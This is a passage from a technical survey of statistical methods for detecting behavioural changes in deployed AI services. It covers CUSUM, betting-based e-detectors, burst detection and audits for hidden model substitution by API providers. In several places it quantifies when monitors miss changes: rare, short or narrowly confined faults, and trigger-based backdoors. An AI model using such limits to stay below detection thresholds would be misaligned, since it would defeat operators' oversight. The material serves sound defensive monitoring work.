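CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, so its guarantees concern the average time between false alarms. If that average is 100 days, the operator of an unchanged service will investigate three or four false alarms a year. If the service also really changes once a year, only about one alarm in five is genuine, even if the detector finds every change.

The operator can check an alarm by resetting the sum to zero and waiting. If the change affects 10% of outputs, a second alarm will nearly always follow within five days, while the chance of a second false alarm in that time is at most about 5%. Two alarms within five days are therefore strong evidence of a change this large.

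The same check provides little evidence about a change affecting 1% of outputs. A second alarm would take 33 days on average if the change were real and 100 days if it were not, and both times vary widely. The operator would learn more by grading every output after the first alarm, which would shorten a single test for this change to about six days.

When the affected share is 0.1%, the average time to an alarm is 87 days with the change and 100 days without it, so an alarm is almost no evidence of whether the service has changed.

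### Charts for rare events

A daily percentage is a coarse statistic when the operator tracks a rare event instead of the overall pass rate. With the specialised judge described earlier, a 1% affected share raises the count from five flags a day to between nine and ten. An alarm set at 11 flags would give a false alarm about every 75 days, and one set at 12 about every 190 days. The operator can't choose a rate in between because flags come in whole numbers.

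The problem gets worse as the event becomes rarer. If it normally occurs once in 10,000 outputs, a daily sample of 500 contains none on 95% of days. A single occurrence then makes that day's measured rate 20 times the normal rate, even though the AI's behaviour has not changed.

A Bernoulli CUSUM updates after every output, rather than from daily percentages, and scores each output by whether an event occurred. For the specialised judge, a flagged output adds 0.637 to the sum and an unflagged one subtracts 0.009. The divergence $I$ is about 0.0032, which is 64 times the divergence for the overall pass rate at the same affected share. With one false alarm per 100 days, the average delay is about 2.5 days instead of 33.

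The sum falls steadily between flags, so the detector needs only the number of outputs from one flag to the next. In this example, a gap of 71 outputs or fewer raises the sum, and a longer gap lowers it. The average gap is 100 outputs in normal operation and 53 after the change.

Other charts plot the gaps between events and raise an alarm when one is unusually short. They suit very rare events because they add a point only when an event occurs. For the event with a normal rate of one in 10,000, each gap has a 1% chance of being 100 outputs or fewer. A chart that raises an alarm at such gaps would give a false alarm about once in 100 gaps, or 2,000 days. If the event becomes ten times as common, the chance rises to 9.5%, and the chart would raise an alarm after about 21 days on average. One gap is weak evidence, so a chart that combines several can detect smaller increases.

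*CGR-CUSUM* (2022) analyses a version for events in continuous time. If $N(t)$ events have occurred by time $t$ and the operator would normally expect $\Lambda(t)$, the sum before any resets is

$$\theta N(t) - (e^{\theta} - 1)\,\Lambda(t)$$

where $e^\theta$ is the factor by which the event rate rises after the change. For the specialised judge, each flag adds 0.637 and each expected flag subtracts 0.89. The operator can raise $\Lambda$ on busy days or for requests that usually attract more false flags, so ordinary variation in traffic need not cause an alarm.

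### E-processes and e-detectors

CUSUM's threshold depends on a model of normal behaviour, so if that model is wrong, the real false-alarm rate can differ greatly from the calculated one. A newer family of methods treats evidence as winnings from a bet, which gives guarantees under weaker assumptions.

An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each output before seeing it. As long as the AI's behaviour has not changed, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. A large gain is therefore evidence of a change. Mathematicians call the bettor's wealth over time an e-process if, without a change, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the bettor stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far.

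The CUSUM scores already define a bet of this kind. With a 10% affected share, each failure multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.2 and each pass multiplies it by 0.95. In normal operation the average multiplier is

$$0.2 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 0.95 = 1$$

After the change it is 1.01. If nothing changes, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most α, by Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939. An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often they check.

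A single bet works poorly when the change comes late. If the change is present from the start, the wealth reaches 20 after about 600 outputs, or just over a day. If the change comes after 30 normal days, the bettor has already lost nearly all its wealth, and recovering takes about another 30 days.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bet at every output and combining the results. If $L_n$ is the multiplier for output $n$, the total wealth of all the bets is

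$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0$$

Raising an alarm when $M_n \ge \gamma$ guarantees a mean time to a false alarm of at least γ, without simulations of normal behaviour. This requires only that the expected multiplier stays at or below 1 before the change, so normal behaviour may vary over time within the limits the operator has set.

One example applies such a detector to the point differences in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games from 2010 to 2018. Normal performance was defined as an average difference of at most −1, and the detector was designed to detect an average above +1. The only assumption was that no game's difference exceeded 80 points, and the threshold guaranteed an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, when LeBron James returned to the team.

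The guarantee can lengthen the delay. Shin and colleagues also describe a version that follows only the most successful bet, as CUSUM does, and warn that a threshold of γ may be very conservative for it. In the example service, that version would take 3.9 days to detect the 10% change instead of 1.8. Adding up all the bets takes about two days, so the guarantee adds almost no delay in that case. When the operator does not know the distributions, the bets have to be more cautious and the delay grows.

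Detection takes longer if the operator limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The stakes of all the bets must then add up to 1, so later bets start with less. Suppose the bet that begins at output $j$ receives $1/(j(j+1))$, and the operator allows a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. By a rough calculation, a 10% change that begins after 30 days takes about six days to detect, and one that begins after a year takes about eight. Shin and colleagues note that the delay with such a guarantee typically grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change begins, so it has no upper limit.

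The size of the change is usually unknown, so any single multiplier could be poorly suited to it. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that an operator can average several e-detectors, each designed for a different size of change, and keep the same false-alarm guarantee.

### Testing language models for behavioural shifts

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses betting to test whether a model still behaves like an earlier version of itself. The test sends the same prompts to both versions and scores each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches which scores distinguish the versions, and the bettor uses it to bet on the next batch. At a 5% false-alarm limit, the test reports a change when the bettor's wealth reaches 20.

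For the main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3 (8B), Gemma (7B) and Mistral (7B) to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. They tested each version 48 times with up to 2,000 answers. For Llama, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer answers to detect more heavily altered ones. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. That is at most one false alarm in 24 runs per model, so the theorem supports the false-alarm limit better than the experiment does.

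The operator can also set a tolerance so that small differences don't trigger an alarm. Richter and colleagues based one tolerance on the effect of adding examples to translation prompts, which raised the average score of Llama's translations from 0.168 to 0.177. They then compared Llama with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297. The test detected the difference in nearly all runs after 100 samples.

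These experiments compare two fixed models, so any change is present from the first prompt rather than starting partway through. The differences were also broad, and Richter and colleagues state that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only in response to a hidden trigger. If a shift as clear as the one in translation affected only 1% of answers, and the scores did not clearly distinguish those answers from the rest, the number of samples needed could rise from 100 to about a million.

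Later work applies betting methods to other kinds of monitoring. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) lists applications to the risk, calibration and fairness of predictive models, and adds a test for credit models. *Who Drifted* applies an e-process to a judge's own grades. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) highlights sequential methods that target only performance-reducing shifts, so that harmless changes do not lead to costly interventions.

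The closest successor for generative AI is the detector in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which monitors a single stream of text or images and does not need the old model to keep running. At each step, the detector uses past data to choose a feature that may have become more common, such as mentions of the atmosphere in restaurant reviews, and bets on it. The return on the bet depends on how strongly the next item shows that feature, compared with the average in a calibration set of normal items.

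Zhou and colleagues tested the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and drafts of clinical notes written by an AI system. For the notes, they used data from the 60 days before and the 60 days after a known model update at a hospital department. In all three settings, the detectors that chose features as they went generally detected changes faster than those with a fixed measure. One version, in which a language model proposed the features, found that clinicians had become less likely to restructure the drafts or remove unnecessary text, which matched the doctors' own impressions of the update.

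The injected changes were large. In the review experiment, the share of reviews mentioning atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The false-alarm guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration set, although 30 items were enough in these experiments. For the example service, a pass rate estimated from 30 grades has a standard error of 7.3 percentage points, about 18 times the fall that a 1% affected share causes.

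## Changes that switch on and off

The delay formulas for CUSUM assume that a change lasts until the detector raises an alarm, but a burst can end first. In the example service, a CUSUM tuned to a 10% affected share, with one false alarm per 100 days, takes 1.8 days on average to detect a lasting change of that size. If the change lasts only one day, the same Brownian approximation gives about a 29% chance of an alarm before it ends. The chance is 19% if the sum is at zero when the change begins.

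An average delay describes such a detector badly, because it leaves out the bursts that the detector misses. Researchers who study transient changes, the usual term for changes that end, therefore measure the probability that the alarm comes while the change is active. If ν is the last normal output before a burst of $L$ outputs, and τ is the output at which the alarm comes, that probability is

$$P(\tau \le \nu + L \mid \tau > \nu)$$

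The condition $\tau > \nu$ excludes runs in which the detector raised a false alarm before the change. An operator can replace $L$ with a fixed time limit, even if the change lasts much longer. Sokolov and colleagues give the example of tracking a moving object, where a system has to recognise a new track within a short interval although the track lasts much longer.

They also argue for controlling false alarms by limiting the probability of one in any stretch of $m$ outputs, given that none has occurred before it, instead of using the average run length. This is a stricter requirement. A detector with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in any one day must have an average run length of at least 99 days. But a long average run length doesn't guarantee a low daily probability, because a detector could raise no alarms for 100 days and then raise one almost immediately afterwards. In their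 simulations, however, four common rules had nearly constant false-alarm rates over time, so converting an average run length into a daily probability worked well.

### What CUSUM loses between bursts

CUSUM adds up scores that tend to be positive during a change and negative otherwise, so normal outputs between two bursts cancel some of the evidence. For Gaussian (normally distributed) grades, the calculation is simple. Let ρ be the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. Egea-Roca, Guépié and colleagues (2022), in *Two Strategies in Transient Change Detection*, show that the scores of $N$ outputs add up to $+N\rho/2$ on average during the change and $-N\rho/2$ in normal operation. If the change is active for a fraction $q$ of the time, the average total before any resets is

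$$q\,\frac{N\rho}{2} - (1-q)\,\frac{N\rho}{2} = N\rho\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The sum therefore rises on average only if the change is active more than half the time. With the pass-or-fail grades of the example service, the break-even point is 49%. A one-day burst adds about 2.4 to the sum, less than half of the 5.55 needed for an alarm. One normal day then subtracts about 2.3, so the sum is almost back where it started when a second burst begins two days after the first.

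The operator can make the cumulative sum rise again by tuning CUSUM to the average shift over time instead of the shift during a burst. The expected score per output is then $q^2\rho/2$, which is always positive but much smaller. If the 10% change is active on one day in five, the average affected share is 2%, and a CUSUM tuned to that share takes about 17 days to raise an alarm.

Retuning does not always help. When one day in five is affected, the original tuning also has an average delay of roughly 17 days, because each affected day has about a 29% chance of causing an alarm by itself. Retuning helps when the bursts are too short to detect individually. If they last only minutes and are spread evenly over each day, the original CUSUM takes about 26 days, while the retuned one still takes about 17.

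### Matching the window to the burst

A moving average avoids the problem of cancelled evidence, because normal outputs from before its window have no effect. Its weakness is that the operator has to choose the window's length. Suppose that a burst of $L$ outputs lowers the average grade by $\varepsilon d$ while it lasts. A window of $W$ outputs that overlaps the burst as much as possible has an average fall of $\varepsilon d$ if $W \le L$, and $\varepsilon d L/W$ if the window is longer than the burst. Dividing by the standard error $\sigma/\sqrt{W}$ gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

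$$\text{SNR}(W) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\varepsilon d}{\sigma}\sqrt{W} & W \le L \\[2ex] \dfrac{\varepsilon d}{\sigma}\,\dfrac{L}{\sqrt{W}} & W \ge L \end{cases}$$

The ratio grows with $W$ until the window covers the whole burst, then shrinks, so it peaks at $W = L$. It falls to half its peak when the window is four times as long as the burst or a quarter as long.

If a one-day burst in the example service has 500 graded outputs and an affected share of 10%, a one-day window that covers it exactly has a ratio of $0.1 \times \sqrt{500} = 2.24$. A single one-sided test at the 5% level then has a power of about 72%, which is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $1.645 - 2.24$. A one-week window containing the whole burst has a ratio of 0.85 and a power of about 21%.

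The table includes two other faults. One affects 50 consecutive outputs, over about two and a half hours, and the other affects 4% of outputs for a week.

| Window | 50 outputs, all affected | One day, 10% affected | One week, 4% affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 outputs | Nearly 100% | 17% | 9% |
| 1 day | 72% | 72% | 23% |
| 7 days | 21% | 21% | 76% |
| 30 days | 11% | 11% | 31% |

The short, severe fault and the one-day fault each affect 50 outputs, so they look the same in any window of a day or longer. In a short window, the severe fault is easy to detect because the outputs it affects are far more concentrated.

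These figures apply when the window lines up with the burst. A sliding window, which moves forward with every output, lines up at some point, but separate daily totals may not. If the burst runs from noon to noon, each of the two daily totals contains half of it, and each test has only about a 30% chance of detecting it. Egea-Roca and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian data and very rare false alarms, the best length for separate blocks approaches half the length of the burst. A burst then contains at least one complete block wherever it begins, but that block holds only half of the available evidence. They still consider blocks useful when data arrive in batches or when the set of sensors keeps changing.

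The 72% figure also applies to a single test. An operator who checks a one-day sliding window after every output, and accepts one false alarm per 100 days, needs a threshold of about 3.1 standard errors. That threshold lowers the chance of an alarm during the one-day burst to about 31%, barely above the 29% for CUSUM, so knowing the exact length of the burst adds little in this case.

### Searching several window lengths

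An operator who does not know how long a burst will last can run several windows at once. Each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm, and four independent tests at the 5% level have an 18.5% chance of at least one. The simplest correction divides the 5% equally, giving each of the four windows in the table 1.25%. This lowers the one-day window's power to detect the one-day burst from 72% to 50%, but the 50-output window detects the short, severe fault almost every time.

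Overlapping windows share data, so their false alarms often coincide and the equal division is stricter than necessary. *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals with Exponential Family Distribution* (Wu, 2022) gives an approximation for the false-alarm probability when a moving-average chart searches every window length in a given range. For the example service, this implies that searching all lengths from 50 outputs to a week raises the threshold from about 3.1 to about 4 standard errors, at the same rate of one false alarm per 100 days. By a rough calculation, the higher threshold halves the chance of detecting the one-day burst. The increase depends mostly on the shortest windows, because a given period contains more nearly independent short windows than long ones. Extending the range from a week to a month would change the threshold very little.

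### Detection rules for bursts

Much of the recent work on transient changes builds on Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov (2012), in *Sequential Detection of Transient Changes*. They treated every alarm after the end of the change as a miss, and looked for a rule that minimises the worst-case probability of a miss while limiting false alarms over a given period. Their answer was a window-limited CUSUM, which they applied to monitoring a drinking-water network. This detector considers only changes that began within the last $M$ outputs:

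$$\max_{1 \le k \le M}\; \sum_{i=n-k+1}^{n} \ell(x_i) \ge b$$

where $\ell(x_i)$ is the same score as in the ordinary CUSUM. (The method of the same name by Xie, Moustakides and Xie uses its window for a different purpose, to estimate the size of the change.)

Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov's later paper, *Detecting a Suddenly Arriving Dynamic Profile of Finite Duration* (2017), deals with changes whose strength varies in a known way while they last. When they optimised their CUSUM-type detector, it became a finite moving average (FMA) rule, which adds up the scores of the last $M$ outputs and ignores shorter stretches. For pass-or-fail grades, an FMA rule counts the failures in a sliding window. The operator therefore needs to know how long the change may last, but not how bad it will be. In 2022, Egea-Roca and colleagues still described it as an open question whether the FMA rule is the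 best of all possible rules.

Sokolov and colleagues connect these rules through a single principle, maximum likelihood, which picks the burst that would best explain the data. What the operator knows about the burst's length determines the rule:

- If the operator knows nothing about the length, the principle leads to the ordinary CUSUM.
- If the operator knows a maximum length, it leads to the window-limited CUSUM.
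- If the operator knows the exact length, it leads to the FMA rule.

CUSUM was designed for lasting changes, but it also suits bursts of unknown length, because the highest value it has reached so far measures the evidence for the most likely past burst, even after the sum itself has fallen. A monitoring system should therefore store the highest value as well as the current one. According to Baron and Malov, a threshold that limits the chance of a false alarm when looking for one transient change also limits it when looking for several, with no further correction.

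Sokolov and colleagues compared the rules on simulated Gaussian data whose mean rose by one standard deviation during a burst, in separate tests with bursts of 5 to 10 observations and bursts of 7 to 15. They set the window to the length of the longest possible burst for the window-limited CUSUM, and to the length of the shortest for the FMA rules. They also tried a modified FMA rule that can raise an alarm before its first window is full, using separate thresholds for the partly filled windows. The table gives the average probability of detection during the burst for the least favourable onset. The false-alarm limits apply to any 10 observations in the tests with shorter bursts and any 15 in the others.

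| Rule | Bursts of 5–10, 5% false alarms | Bursts of 5–10, 0.1% | Bursts of 7–15, 5% | Bursts of 7–15, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 63.3% | 12.9% | 78.1% | 31.7% |
| Window-limited CUSUM | 63.5% | 17.3% | 78.3% | 32.5% |
| FMA | 62.1% | 15.6% | 76.8% | 28.2% |
| Modified FMA | 66.3% | 16.7% | 79.5% | 29.6% |

The choice of rule changes the result by less than 5 percentage points in every column. The length of the burst matters more than the rule, and the false-alarm limit matters far more. For the shorter bursts, lowering the limit from 5% to 0.1% reduces detection from about two thirds to about one sixth.

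The modified FMA rule does best at the 5% limit. Much of its advantage over the classical FMA rule comes from the start of monitoring, when the classical rule is still warming up. Once the first window is full, the two rules work the same way, so the modification is most useful for a detector that restarts often. The window-limited CUSUM does best when false alarms must be very rare.

Egea-Roca and colleagues found a different ranking, with the FMA rule beating both the window-limited CUSUM and separate blocks. They simulated a shift of half a standard deviation and required an alarm within 100 observations. The two results are compatible because an FMA window that matches a known time limit uses all the evidence, whereas Sokolov and colleagues had to set their window to the shortest of several possible lengths. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021)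 also warns that the FMA rule seems sensitive to a mismatch between the window and the burst.

How hard a burst is to detect depends on the number of observations multiplied by ρ, the squared shift, so these simulations can be compared with the example service. For a one-day burst at a 10% affected share, this product is $500 \times 0.1^2 = 5$, the same as for five observations shifted by a full standard deviation. The burst is therefore as hard to detect as the shortest ones that Sokolov and colleagues simulated.

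### Gamma-ray bursts

Astronomers have had to detect bursts of unknown length since satellites first picked up gamma-ray bursts in the late 1960s. These flashes from distant exploding stars last from a fraction of a second to a few minutes. *Poisson-FOCuS* (Ward, Dilillo and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem for small satellites, which record a photon about every 500 microseconds but fewer than one burst a day.

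Two recorded bursts need different windows. A short, intense one stands out when each photon count covers 0.2 seconds, but disappears when each covers 2 seconds. A fainter one lasting about ten seconds shows the opposite pattern. Satellites have therefore traditionally compared photon counts with the expected background over several window lengths, often doubling from one to the next. A burst whose length falls between two of these window lengths is harder to detect.

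The history of these instruments shows how much window length can matter. The older BATSE instrument used only a few detection criteria, while its successor on the Fermi satellite has 120 and another on the Swift satellite has more than 800. In many cases the extra criteria did not find more bursts, but better coverage of different window lengths did. In its first four years, the Fermi instrument detected 953 gamma-ray bursts, and 135 of them (14%) triggered it on window lengths that BATSE's software did not test. Most of those windows were longer than BATSE's maximum of about one second. BATSE would not necessarily have missed all 135, since a bright burst can trigger more than one window.

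Poisson-FOCuS removes the gaps between window lengths by doing the equivalent of checking every length. Ward and colleagues prove that for every fixed window, a CUSUM tuned to a suitable burst intensity raises an alarm whenever the window does. That CUSUM must also raise at least as many false alarms at the same threshold, so the proof does not show that CUSUM is better at equal false-alarm rates. Their algorithm calculates the CUSUM for every possible intensity at once. CUSUMs tuned to low intensities respond to long, faint bursts, and those tuned to high intensities respond to short, bright ones.

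Checking each length separately would take too much computation for a small satellite. For each possible starting time, the algorithm needs only the number of photons detected since then and the number expected from the background. It discards starting times that can no longer give the strongest evidence for any intensity. Ward and colleagues report that this takes half as much computation as the usual grid of windows.

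A follow-up study, *Gamma-ray burst detection with Poisson-FOCuS and other trigger algorithms* (2023), tested the method on simulated bursts modelled on real ones. The method detected more of these bursts than programs designed to imitate the Fermi and BATSE triggers. It also performed as well as an exhaustive search given the true background rate, except where errors in its own background estimate reduced its performance.

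### Applying these methods to AI outputs

The background is easier to estimate for a satellite than for an AI service. Gamma-ray bursts last seconds or minutes at most, while the background usually changes over minutes to days, so an algorithm can largely separate the two. In a deployed AI system, the mix of requests can change within hours, and a fault may last about as long. A one-day fall in the pass rate could therefore come from a fault or from unusually difficult requests.

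Like CUSUM, the standard rules require the distribution of grades during the burst, which the operator can usually only guess. FMA rules and searches over many intensities need less information about that distribution, but they still need a reliable baseline.

The assumption of independent grades is also doubtful, because one conversation can contribute several outputs to the sample. If each conversation contributes five graded outputs with a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is $1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$ times as large as for independent outputs. With the old threshold, the one-day test then raises a false alarm 13% of the time instead of 5%. Correcting the threshold restores the 5% rate but lowers the test's power to detect the one-day burst from 72% to about 45%. Faults that follow a user through a conversation, like the sticky routing error of 2025, create such correlation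 even when normal outputs are independent.

*Sequential detection of transient changes in stochastic-dynamical systems* relaxes the assumption by adapting the window-limited CUSUM to systems whose unknown internal state affects the measurements. But the adapted method requires a statistical model of how that state behaves, and an operator has no comparable model of a conversation with a language model.

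None of these studies of bursts tested its rules on language-model outputs. Sokolov and colleagues used simulated data, and the other applications include water networks, satellite navigation and photon counts. Richter and colleagues tested their betting test on language models, but not on changes that end.

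## Changes confined to certain requests, users or triggers

A change confined to certain requests may last for months, unlike a burst. Researchers have studied such changes in real language models mainly by auditing commercial APIs, where a provider can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one. The affected share ε is the fraction of requests the cheaper model answers, so these audits show how detection depends on ε when the outputs are real text.

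### Audits of partial model substitution

Random mixing greatly weakens a test that compares all the outputs at once. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a compressed copy, which stores the model's weights less precisely and is cheaper to run. They then applied model equality testing, which compares two sources' answers to the same prompts by measuring how often the same token appears in the same position. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed copy, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time. This was the same as its false-alarm rate, so an alarm was no evidence of substitution. For smaller models, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when the compressed copy gave every answer. Compression changes a model's answers only slightly, and a substitution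 that changed them more would be easier to detect.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. It requires a trusted local copy of the advertised model, so it works only for models whose weights are public. The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the API once each, and runs each prompt 100 times on the local copy.
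2. A scoring program looks up where each token of an answer stood in the local copy's ranking of possible next tokens, and averages the logarithms of these ranks.
3. For each prompt, the auditor finds the percentile of the API's score among the 100 local scores.
4. If the API serves the advertised model, the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard test, the Cramér–von Mises test, measures how far they depart from that pattern.

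Suppose that the substitute's percentiles have the cumulative distribution $G(x)$. With an affected share of ε, the auditor sees $F(x) = (1-\varepsilon)x + \varepsilon G(x)$, and the distance that the test measures is

$$\int_0^1 (F(x)-x)^2\,dx = \varepsilon^2 \int_0^1 (G(x)-x)^2\,dx$$

Zhu and colleagues show that the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to this distance, so the number grows as 1/ε² for small shares, as it does for an average.

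They summarise the test's power by averaging it over every share of requests that could be substituted, from 0 to 100%. A test unaffected by substitution would score 0.05, its false-alarm rate. The rank-based test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when the substitute was the same model with a hidden prompt that removed its restrictions. It scored between 0.39 and 0.64 for heavily compressed models (4 bits per weight) and between 0.05 and 0.13 for lightly compressed ones (8 bits). If power jumped from zero to one at a single share, that share would be 11% for a score of 0.89 and 61% for a score of 0.39. Power actually rises gradually, so these shares are only a rough guide to how much substitution the test can detect.

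Both tests work best when the auditor knows the provider's settings, but honest providers serve the same model with different temperatures (which control how randomly the model picks tokens), repetition penalties or default system prompts. Formatting can also affect the results. One provider in Zhu and colleagues' audit left out the space at the start of each answer, and model equality testing flagged it in every trial. With the space restored, the test flagged it in 21% of trials.

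### Counting individual anomalies

A test from October 2026 deals with such differences by looking for single answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, reason that a provider's settings shift the whole batch of answers together, while a substitute adds individual answers that stay unusual under any temperature. The test runs each answer through a local copy of the model and computes how surprising it is:

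$$z = \frac{\sum_t (u_t - \bar{u}_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t v_t}}$$

Here $u_t$ is the surprise of token $t$ (the negative logarithm of its probability), and $\bar{u}_t$ and $v_t$ are the mean and variance of that surprise if the advertised model had written the token. The auditor chooses the temperature at which the batch's total $z$ is closest to zero, which removes the shared shift, and then counts the answers with $z$ above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the auditor generates answers locally under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and uses the configuration that produces the most such answers. In the experiments with 200 answers, the thresholds were between 5 and 8.

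An audit takes 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, and two to eight minutes of computation on one graphics processor. Mei and colleagues tested 16 combinations of advertised model, substitute and type of request. When 10% of requests went to the substitute, the test's power was at least 69% in 13 combinations, with a median of 99%. The median fell to 55% when 5% of requests went to the substitute. The table gives the power for some of the combinations.

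| Advertised model, substitute and answer length | 5% substituted, 200 requests | 10%, 200 requests | 25%, 200 requests | 10%, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, an unrelated model (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), short | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, a cheaper sibling, short | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, its previous release from another provider, long | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
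| Qwen3.8-27B, its previous release from the developer, long | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

Doubling the number of requests does not fully make up for halving the affected share. For the Gemma sibling, 400 requests with 5% substituted contain 20 substituted answers on average, the same as 200 requests with 10% substituted, but the power is 51% instead of 89%. The larger batch contains more unusual answers from the advertised model, so the threshold has to rise.

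The last row of the table shows the test's main weakness. The previous release, served by its developer, wrote long answers that were not unusual under the newer model, so the test had little to count. The power figures also come from simulated mixtures of the substitute's real answers and answers generated locally by the advertised model, so they do not include the varied settings of a real provider.

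The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9% across 26 providers' endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests). Those figures exclude ten endpoints with unusual settings. One of these adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 99% of audits with long answers. If the plausible configurations had not included repetition penalties, the test would have flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers. When Mei and colleagues gave the rank-based test the same broad set of configurations, its power to detect 10% substitution fell to zero. This does not contradict the results of Zhu and colleagues, who gave both models identical settings.

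Customers of closed models have no local copy to compare against. For them, *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, to which the model repeatedly gives the same answer, even if it is wrong. In tests, models repeated their own recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time. A mismatch is therefore an imperfect version of the mark described earlier. In simulated audits with two rounds of questions, the method reached 95% power once substitutes received 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models. These shares are usually larger than the tail test needs, but the method requires only API access. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models, which is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%.

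### When a few strong deviations are detectable

Higher criticism is the general theory behind counting anomalies. It concerns samples in which a few observations deviate strongly and the rest are normal. David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed it in a 2004 paper on sparse mixtures, which Mei and colleagues cite.

Suppose the judge in the example service gives each output a continuous score, and normal scores follow a bell curve. A fault affects 15 of the month's 15,000 outputs and raises their scores by four standard deviations. The average score moves by only half a standard error, so a test of the average at the 5% level has a power of about 12%. The operator could instead count the outputs that score more than four standard deviations above the normal average. A normal month contains about 0.5 of them, and a month with the fault contains about eight. An alarm triggered by three or more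 such outputs has a false-alarm rate of 1.3% and a power of 99%.

The best cutoff depends on the fault, which the operator does not know in advance. Higher criticism therefore tries every cutoff and keeps the most surprising result. It converts each score into a p-value, the probability that a normal output would score at least as high, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest:

$$\text{HC} = \max_{i \le n/2} \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\left(i/n - p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\left(1-p_{(i)}\right)}}$$

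If nothing has changed, about a fraction $p_{(i)}$ of the p-values should lie at or below $p_{(i)}$. The statistic is the difference between this and the actual fraction, $i/n$, divided by the expected noise.

Donoho and Jin worked out how strong the deviations must be. Write the affected share as $n^{-\beta}$ and the shift as $\sqrt{2r\log n}$ standard deviations. For very large samples, detection is possible when

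$$r > \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34 \\[1ex] \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2 & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

Higher criticism can detect faults above this boundary and does not require the values of β or $r$, while every test fails below it. The formula covers faults that affect fewer than about $\sqrt{n}$ outputs, which is 122 when $n$ is 15,000. When a fault affects more outputs, shifts too small to make any single output look unusual can still add up to a detectable change in the average.

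For 15 affected outputs in 15,000, β is 0.72 and the boundary lies at a shift of about two standard deviations. This estimate is optimistic for a sample of this size, because at that shift, counting the outputs beyond four standard deviations would trigger an alarm only about 5% of the time.

The approach also needs scores that can be extreme, so it doesn't work with pass-or-fail grades, which record every failure the same way. The operator must know how often normal outputs produce extreme scores. This is hard to estimate from a 30-day baseline, which would contain hardly any scores beyond four standard deviations. If extreme scores are more common than the bell curve predicts, there will be more false alarms than expected.

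### Monitoring groups separately

Affected outputs that look normal individually may still share a feature such as a topic, a language or a customer. In the example service, a change halves the pass rate for one kind of request, which makes up 1% of the traffic. A test of the overall pass rate takes 124 days to detect the change, but a test of this group alone needs 10 outputs, which takes two days at five a day. An alarm at five or more failures in 10 has a power of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 3.3%.

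The operator does not know which group to watch and so must test them all. With 100 groups, a false alarm would be almost certain unless the operator divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm equally among them, as with several window lengths. This division, called the Bonferroni correction, leaves 0.05% for each group. The test then needs 25 outputs, or five days. Detection is 2.5 times slower than if the operator knew which group to watch, while pooling all the groups makes it about 60 times slower.

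Monitoring each group separately works poorly for a change that affects all groups slightly. If 10% of all outputs are affected, an overall test needs about 620 outputs, which takes just over a day to collect, but collecting that many from one group takes 124 days. An operator who does not know which kind of change to expect needs to monitor both overall and within each group.

*Who Drifted* compares the two approaches on real graded text, a stream of 1,200 AI assistant answers on six topics, scored on five qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. From the 300th answer onwards, the creative-writing answers came from a set that a strong judge had rated as unhelpful but a cheap judge had rated highly. The cheap judge scored every answer, and the strong judge scored a random sample. One monitor pooled the topics and ran a betting test for each quality, while the other ran a separate test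 for each of the 30 topic-quality pairs. The table gives the share of 60 simulated runs that ended without an alarm.

| Change in creative writing | Answers scored by the strong judge | Pooled monitor | Separate monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 100% | 98% |
| Mild | 20% | 100% | 50% |
| Mild | 30% | 100% | About 28% |
| Severe | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| Severe | 30% | 58% | 5% |

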